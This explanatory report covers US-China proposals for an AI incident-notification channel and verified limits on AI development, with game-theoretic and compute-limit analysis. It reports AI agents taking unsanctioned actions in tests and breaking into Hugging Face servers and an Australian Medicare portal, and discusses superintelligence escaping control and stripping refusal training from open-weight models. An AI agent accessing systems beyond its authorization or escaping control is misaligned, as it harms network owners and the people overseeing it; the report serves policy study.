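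Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Neither rule fits the channel well. Fifteen days is too long for a warning, and the Chinese rule mainly addresses operators whose own networks are harmed, so it may not cover a laboratory whose agent breaks into someone else's network.

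The governments would also have to agree on a threshold, and the experts VOA interviewed do not draw it in the same place. Triolo expects one trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Applied to cases like those of 2026, the two tests give different answers:

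| Incident in the other country | Unauthorized access | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies statistics from a government health portal | Alert | No alert |
| Agents break into a website that distributes AI models | Alert | Doubtful |
| An agent's attack shuts down a hospital | Alert | Alert |
| A badly tested AI fails and halts payments abroad, without any break-in | No alert | Alert |

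Each test would miss some incidents, and Triolo does not suggest using his alone. Using both would cover the reckless deployment in the last row, but it would also produce many alerts about small events. AISI's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during a single set of tests, and officials who receive a stream of such reports may read an important one too late.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behavior during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons. A channel for accidents is easier to build than one for attacks, because a government that has ordered an attack will not announce it.

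The people at each end of the channel would need technical training. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that existing lines lack people with this training and are slow. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, while OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. Triolo suggests placing the staff in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. So far the talks have been part of the trade negotiations, with the Treasury secretary in a leading role, which gives the channel political weight but no obvious technical institution to host it.

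Triolo also thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A useful alert might reveal a secret model's capabilities or an unrepaired flaw. The receiving government could then tell its spies about the flaw rather than warn its hospitals. The sender could limit the danger by first sharing only what the victim needs to block the agents, such as the accounts and addresses they use, and sharing the rest once a repair is available.

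Both governments also need a procedure for following up on alerts. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes consultation and review after each incident, along with shared definitions, routine exchanges of information and notification procedures. The proposal is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries regularly discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The paper argues that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

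One government can prepare some of these parts without the other:

| Part | Can one government do it alone? | Announced by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties for companies | Yes | None designed for the channel |
| Threshold for an alert | No, though it can publish its own | Only that incidents must be "serious" |
| Trained staff | Yes, at its own end | No |
| Protection of sensitive information | Partly | No |
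| Procedure after an alert | No | No |

The United States could require its laboratories to report escapes within a day, and staff an office around the clock, before China agreed to anything. That would help Australia as well as China. But an American office cannot make a laboratory in Shanghai report anything, and the quality of the warnings Washington receives depends on Chinese rules and officials.

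### How soon a warning could arrive

No government can pass on news of an accident that the company responsible has not noticed. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, so even the best channel would have delivered that alert a week late. A channel would have helped Australia more. A prompt alert about the Medicare portal would have avoided the 30-day delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email, though not the 54 days before the discovery.

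Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. In such a case, the victim's government could ask its counterpart to have laboratories search their records, rather than wait for an alert. A laboratory may then discover its own accident days earlier. This would require a duty to search on request, which neither government has announced.

### Whether the other side would believe it

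Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that no attack was under way. A channel would let them give that assurance, though how useful the assurance was would depend on how often the sender would lie.

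Let q be the chance, in American eyes, that an intrusion from China is deliberate. Let a be the chance that Beijing sends a message calling it an accident when it is one, and f the chance that Beijing sends the same message falsely after a deliberate attack. Once the message arrives, the chance that the intrusion is deliberate becomes

q × f / (q × f + (1 − q) × a)

Suppose that q is 80% and a is 90%. These are invented numbers:

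| Chance of a false message after a deliberate attack (f) | Deliberate, if the message comes | Deliberate, if no message comes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 57% | 97% |
| 10% | 31% | 97% |

If Beijing would be as likely to claim an accident after an attack as after a real accident, the claim should not change the American estimate. If it would falsely claim an accident after only 30% of attacks, the claim lowers the estimated probability of an attack from 80% to 57%. That would be enough to change the decision in the earlier example based on RAND's exercise, where officials had to be more than 75% sure before confronting China.

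A spy who has broken into a network loses that access by revealing it, so an alert is good evidence that the intrusion was an accident if it arrives before the victim notices anything or helps the victim shut the AI agents out. A denial that comes only after the victim complains is much weaker evidence.

With a working channel, officials may read the absence of a message as a sign of hostility, as the right-hand column suggests. But a laboratory can't report an accident it hasn't noticed. If laboratories noticed only 20% of accidents in time, silence would raise an 80% estimate of hostility to only about 82%, even with f at 10%. Officials who wrongly assumed that the other side's laboratories notice nearly every accident would raise the estimate to 97% and might act on it. The channel could therefore make a crisis worse unless each government knows roughly how well the other's companies monitor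 their agents, which is a good reason to exchange testing and monitoring practices in calm times.

Open-weight models complicate a US-China channel for AI incidents. In July, Xi urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If agents running on a published Chinese model attack an American company, Beijing may be able to say truthfully that no Chinese laboratory is involved, without knowing who is running the agents.

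### The hotline and the Chernobyl convention

Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington had handed messages to a telegraph company's courier (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Lawfare). The two governments later used the hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying toward the area. The message prevented a possible misunderstanding because Johnson knew what his own aircraft were doing. The hotline did not restrain either side's weapons programs, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold by the mid-1980s.

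The closer precedent for accidents is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Fallout reached countries that had no say in how the Soviet Union built or ran the reactor, and Britain restricted sales of sheep from some Welsh hills until 2012. Governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion, during the Cold War, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it. It obliges a country that has an accident to notify the countries it may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, but lets that country judge whether the danger abroad is significant. Notification of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. In 2017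 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there.

The convention on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl shows that rivals can agree on warnings. But a country downwind of a reactor can detect radiation without being notified, and the mixture of isotopes indicates where it came from. An AI agent in a server leaves much less certain evidence of its origin. An AI channel modeled on the convention would also probably leave out military laboratories, whose accidents are the most easily mistaken for attacks.

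### What stays with each government

Neither the hotline nor the convention restricted the dangerous activity. Governments did not agree on a civil reactor safety treaty until 1994, eight years after the notification convention. The US-China channel has the same limit. If a Chinese company is about to put an AI system in charge of a power grid after too little testing, there is no incident to report yet. A prompt alert after a failure might reduce the harm by letting other countries disconnect shared systems in time, but it would not make the failure less likely.

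The exchange of testing practices comes closer to that decision. A Chinese laboratory that is careless because it lacks good tests could use American ones, and an American laboratory could likewise use Chinese ones. But a laboratory rushing to catch up would skip the tests even if it had them. The understanding on military decisions does call for restraint on each side, but an outsider can hardly check whether a person approved an operation.

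American officials have said explicitly that they want nothing more binding. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November he said that the two countries could set up safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

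Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still sees value in talks, which could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and his co-author, Mark Beall, are more hopeful. In *Ahead of Beijing*, they argue that neither country can manage some AI risks alone, so working together on them is "not a concession".

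The events of November support McGuire's view of the limits, but they also suggest that the talks are more durable than he might fear. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still met. Military officials from both countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

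The channel depends largely on Trump and Xi getting along. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Trump has two years left in office. Earlier channels worked poorly when relations were bad. According to Logogram, American calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. In 2022 China canceled the maritime safety talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. An AI accident would be hardest to tell from an attack during a dispute over Taiwan, which is also when Beijing has been least likely to answer calls.

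## Proposals for verified limits on AI development

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 does not limit what AI either country can build. Some researchers want the two governments to limit AI development and let each other verify compliance. Many Americans think this is naive. They expect China to build superintelligence if it can, so they want the United States to build it first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended racing to human-level AI through a program like the Manhattan Project.

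In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two beliefs behind such a race but argue that anyone who holds them should oppose it. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival above everything else.

### Three dangers, even for the winner

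A race to build superintelligence could lead to war before anyone had built it. If superintelligence could neutralize a country's nuclear deterrent, Chinese and Russian leaders would see an American project as a threat to their countries' existence and might risk a limited attack on its data centers. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack and doubt all of them. China might not realize what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its project, but one that large would probably not stay secret. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a close race, which would leave no spare months for safety work.

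Good security would not solve the problem, because if China could not keep pace by stealing the results, it would have more reason to attack.

Even if the United States finished first, it would have to control the system. An AI able to defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped. It would be harder to control than other AI, because an advantage that large probably requires very fast progress. Methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on the new one, and researchers would have little time to find others.

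Even a fully obedient system would leave the problem of who gives it orders. The few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country that the system gave their country over others, which would make a coup far easier. A hurried, secret project would also give Congress and the public little say in how to prevent one. Americans who want to win the race to protect democracy could therefore lose their democracy to a coup.

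The argument works only on people who accept its two premises, and James Fearon, for example, doubts that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent. It also has little bearing on a company that rushes to install an ordinary AI system in a power grid.

### Two descriptions of the same choice

Some advocates of racing accept that a race is dangerous but think it will happen anyway, because each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates that view with the table below. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. Each cell shows what one state gets, and the table is the same for its rival.

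| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives a state a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race turn the situation into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They use these numbers:

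| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If its rival races, a state is still better off racing too, because its payoff is 1 instead of 0. But if the rival holds back, racing lowers the state's payoff by 8.

Verification does a different job in each game. Let p be the chance, in one state's view, that its rival will hold back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10 × p on average, and racing is worth 2 × p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if

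p > 1/9

so the state has to be only about 11% sure of its rival. Inspections can provide that much confidence even if they miss a lot.

In the prisoner's dilemma no value of p is high enough, because even a state with proof that its rival is holding back can get 4 by racing alone. Inspections help if the other side acts on what they find. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the victim to resume racing, which leaves the cheat with 2 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2 × d on average, which is less than the 3 a state gets by complying only if d is above one half.

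The 11% figure depends heavily on the scores Katzke and Futerman chose. They rated racing alongside a rival only one point better than holding back while it races. Someone who thinks the loser would be at the winner's mercy might score losing at −20 instead of 0, and the state would then have to be more than 72% sure that its rival would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race is nearly as bad as losing one, since it may end in war or in an AI that nobody controls. How good inspections have to be therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose a race than to be in one, which nobody can reliably estimate.

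They also describe a case in which a government that cares only about survival would race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that cut the Chinese risk from 20% to below 10% would be enough to change this decision.

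### How restraint becomes the better choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma in three steps. The last column below shows the result of applying the calculation above to their numbers.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
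| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Doubt the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |

They put a lower value on a race because they see several separate dangers in it. Besides a takeover by misaligned AI, these include the misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, institutions breaking down under rapid change, and a gradual, unplanned transfer of power to AI systems. Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions addresses only the takeover. The other dangers call for laws, treaties and time to adapt, and a race would leave less time. It would also leave less time for safety research. If AI improved twice as fast, researchers could use each generation of models for only half as long before the next one replaced it.

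Racing alone is less valuable because a small lead may not let anyone dominate. A state might need to be many generations ahead to dominate, and a rival that can steal models will rarely fall that far behind.

Only the last step produces a trust dilemma. Before it, racing is never worse than holding back, so a cautious government would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would bring other benefits, such as shared safety research and rules that keep careful developers from losing out to careless ones. Readers who doubt that the United States and China could cooperate so well will not accept the full increase. An increase to 4 would still produce a trust dilemma, but each side would have to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that their numbers are meant only to rank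 the outcomes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think deterrence and cooperation may strengthen each other. Threats of sabotage could delay the most dangerous projects for a while, and cooperation could make better use of each year of delay. If deterrence doubled the time available for safety research and cooperation doubled the progress made each year, together they would quadruple total progress. But threats could also create so much hostility that cooperation fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore firmly recommend cooperation but remain undecided about deterrence.

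In October 2026 they returned to the subject with Matthew Rendall. They argue that a country in a race could lose it, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. Arms races have always carried the first two dangers, but the third is new because missiles had no aims of their own to pursue. Rendall and colleagues agree that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, but they are less confident than Katzke and Futerman about limits. They ask whether states would accept the monitoring that limits require, and they expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

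### What inspectors would check

Patell and Guest explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that inspectors checking an agreement to limit AI have to find out whether the AI systems they know about comply, and whether there are others they do not know about. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about finding hidden projects, because the most advanced AI still needs enormous data centers.

| What inspectors would check | How | What could escape them |
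|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Satellite images, electricity use | Work spread over many smaller sites |
| Advanced chips | Production and sales records | Chips sold before the agreement |
| Work inside a known data center | Outside auditors, controls built into chips | Anything the host conceals as a military or trade secret |
| People | Whistleblowers, movements of leading researchers | Projects whose staff stay silent |

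Governments rarely agree to this much openness. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare mainly because inspections good enough to catch cheating often reveal too much about a country's defenses. Inspectors checking a base for forbidden missiles also see what else is there. The problem is worst with technologies that have similar military and civilian uses and are found throughout the economy.

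Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty that covers all AI. They think a treaty on superintelligence would be more feasible, because a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI work and the economy would not yet depend on it. Governments could also keep the computers that train the largest models separate from the ones their armed forces use, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

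A limit based on a project's purpose seems hard to enforce in the industry of 2026. Leading companies sell each new general-purpose model to businesses and also use it to build the next one, so an inspector could not easily tell which data center housed an attempt to build superintelligence. A limit on computing power avoids this problem because inspectors only have to measure a project's size. The EU's AI Act already uses a computing threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But a limit on computing power would also stop large, harmless projects, so companies would fight it harder.

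*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere on demand. The institute is a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Governments that disagree about the danger today could still agree to build the Off Switch, because building it would not commit them to using it. The institute concedes that the plan would be difficult and would delay the benefits of AI, and that a halt might last decades. Much of the design work remains, and the agenda's roughly 400 open questions include how governments could make sure that computers they already know about are not violating a halt.

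### What one country could show by itself

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure its rivals without an agreement. The United States would continue developing AI but convince others that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. This would reduce the risk that a frightened rival attacks first.

The promise is hard to make credible because rivals have to believe it will hold after the balance of power has changed. Presidents who break public vows usually lose support among voters and allies. But a country with a decisive advantage might not care what its allies thought, and its voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary. A vow is convincing only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Spending money to show good faith does not solve this, because an aggressive government would gladly spend it too if that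 let it finish its project without interference.

Some of the proposed measures are ordinary politics. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike. AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. None of these would reassure Beijing much by itself. Officials leave, presidents have ordered air strikes without asking Congress, and developers can't yet make models follow such documents reliably. New rules for AI weapons might even convince a rival that the weapons were nearly ready.

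As a stronger measure, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive government would then have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time. But losing the chips might matter little to a country about to dominate the world. Patell and Guest also think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

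Their best argument is that rivals are uncertain. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI could cancel their nuclear deterrent, that the United States will get such an AI, or that it would use one against them. If so, modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from risking a war.

These measures all address what a government intends. An American promise to respect sovereignty would not have prevented the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, because nobody intended it. Rendall and colleagues describe how one country can reduce the risk of accidents by sharing safety technology with its rivals. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident either. A government that found a better way to keep AI under control could publish it for the same reason.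 Rivals would probably adopt it, though a careless one might leave it out to save time.

### Cheats, outsiders and published models

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest germ-weapons program in history. The convention had no inspections. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the program who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their own program. Trust dilemmas fail through this kind of suspicion, and inspections might have helped. The United States and the Soviet Union did better with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let each side inspect the other's bases. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. AI training runs, however, are much harder to count than missiles.

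Katzke and Futerman argue that a rational state would have no reason to cheat, because a race is so dangerous for everyone. This assumes that leaders agree about the danger. President Trump, who says that whoever wins AI wins, seems to see a prisoner's dilemma, and so might Chinese leaders who believe him. Katzke and Futerman accept that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want penalties to deter cheating, but they note that few people have worked out concrete proposals. Economic sanctions are the obvious starting point.

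Countries that never sign are a smaller problem at first. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on AGI in 37 countries, but few of these could have paid for the largest data centers. Many of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so a group that included the United States and its allies could refuse to supply outsiders. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and argued that countries should be willing to bomb a data center that violated a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understood the danger of a race, the fear of such a conflict might be enough. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the projects that matter now, but a smaller share as advanced AI became cheaper to build.

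No agreement can recall a published model, so a limit would have to take effect before anyone published a truly dangerous one. Against models that are already public, governments would have to rely on defenses such as fixing flaws in software. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that even a harmless model can complicate a halt if it helps more people do advanced AI research, because the halt then has to include all of them. Inspectors would also have to count further training of published models, or developers could start from one and stay under the limit.

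### How long a limit on computing power would last

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or nearly a threefold fall each year. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the fall at about sixfold a year. A fixed limit on computing power that is safe today therefore becomes unsafe later, even if everyone obeys it.

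Suppose that inspectors detect every project above some limit, and that a dangerous system needs M times as much computing power as the limit allows. If needs fall by a factor of g each year, developers can build a dangerous system under the limit after

T = log M / log g

years. With a tenfold margin, the limit lasts about 2.1 years if needs fall threefold a year and about 1.3 years if they fall sixfold.

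Defenses lengthen this time. Suppose governments and companies repair so much software, and add so many backups, that a system has to be ten times larger before it can do the same harm. The margin is then a hundredfold. The rates come from the estimates above, but the limit and the margins are invented, so the results are only illustrative:

| | Needs fall threefold a year | Needs fall sixfold a year |
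|---|---|---|
| Limit with a tenfold margin | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| The same limit with tenfold better defenses | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The defenses add as much time as the limit itself gave. They would add less without a limit, because developers would also use more computing power every year. From 2010 to 2024, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If it kept growing fourfold a year while the computing power needed fell threefold a year, the defenses would add about 11 months, instead of 2.1 years with a limit. If the computing power needed fell sixfold a year, they would add about nine months instead of 1.3 years.

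Governments could also lower the limit as the computing power needed fell. To keep a tenfold margin, they would have to cut the limit within two years to a ninth of its original level at the slower rate, or to one thirty-sixth at the faster rate. Inspectors would have to watch many smaller data centers, most of them doing ordinary business, and more companies would have secrets to protect. The need to keep lowering the limit is the main reason to doubt that limits on computing power can last for decades, although such limits might slow the discovery of better methods if researchers need large experiments to find them.

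A few years could still matter. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it may take several years to develop chips with built-in controls, which could enforce limits without revealing much about what a data center is doing. A limit that lasted 2.1 years might expire before the chips were ready, while one that lasted 4.2 years might not.

Defenses could also make an agreement easier to reach. In the harsher version of the trust dilemma, where a state that held back alone got −20, it had to be more than 72% sure that its rival would hold back too. If backups and repaired software cut that loss to −10, it would have to be only about 58% sure, and inspections that were too weak before might be good enough.
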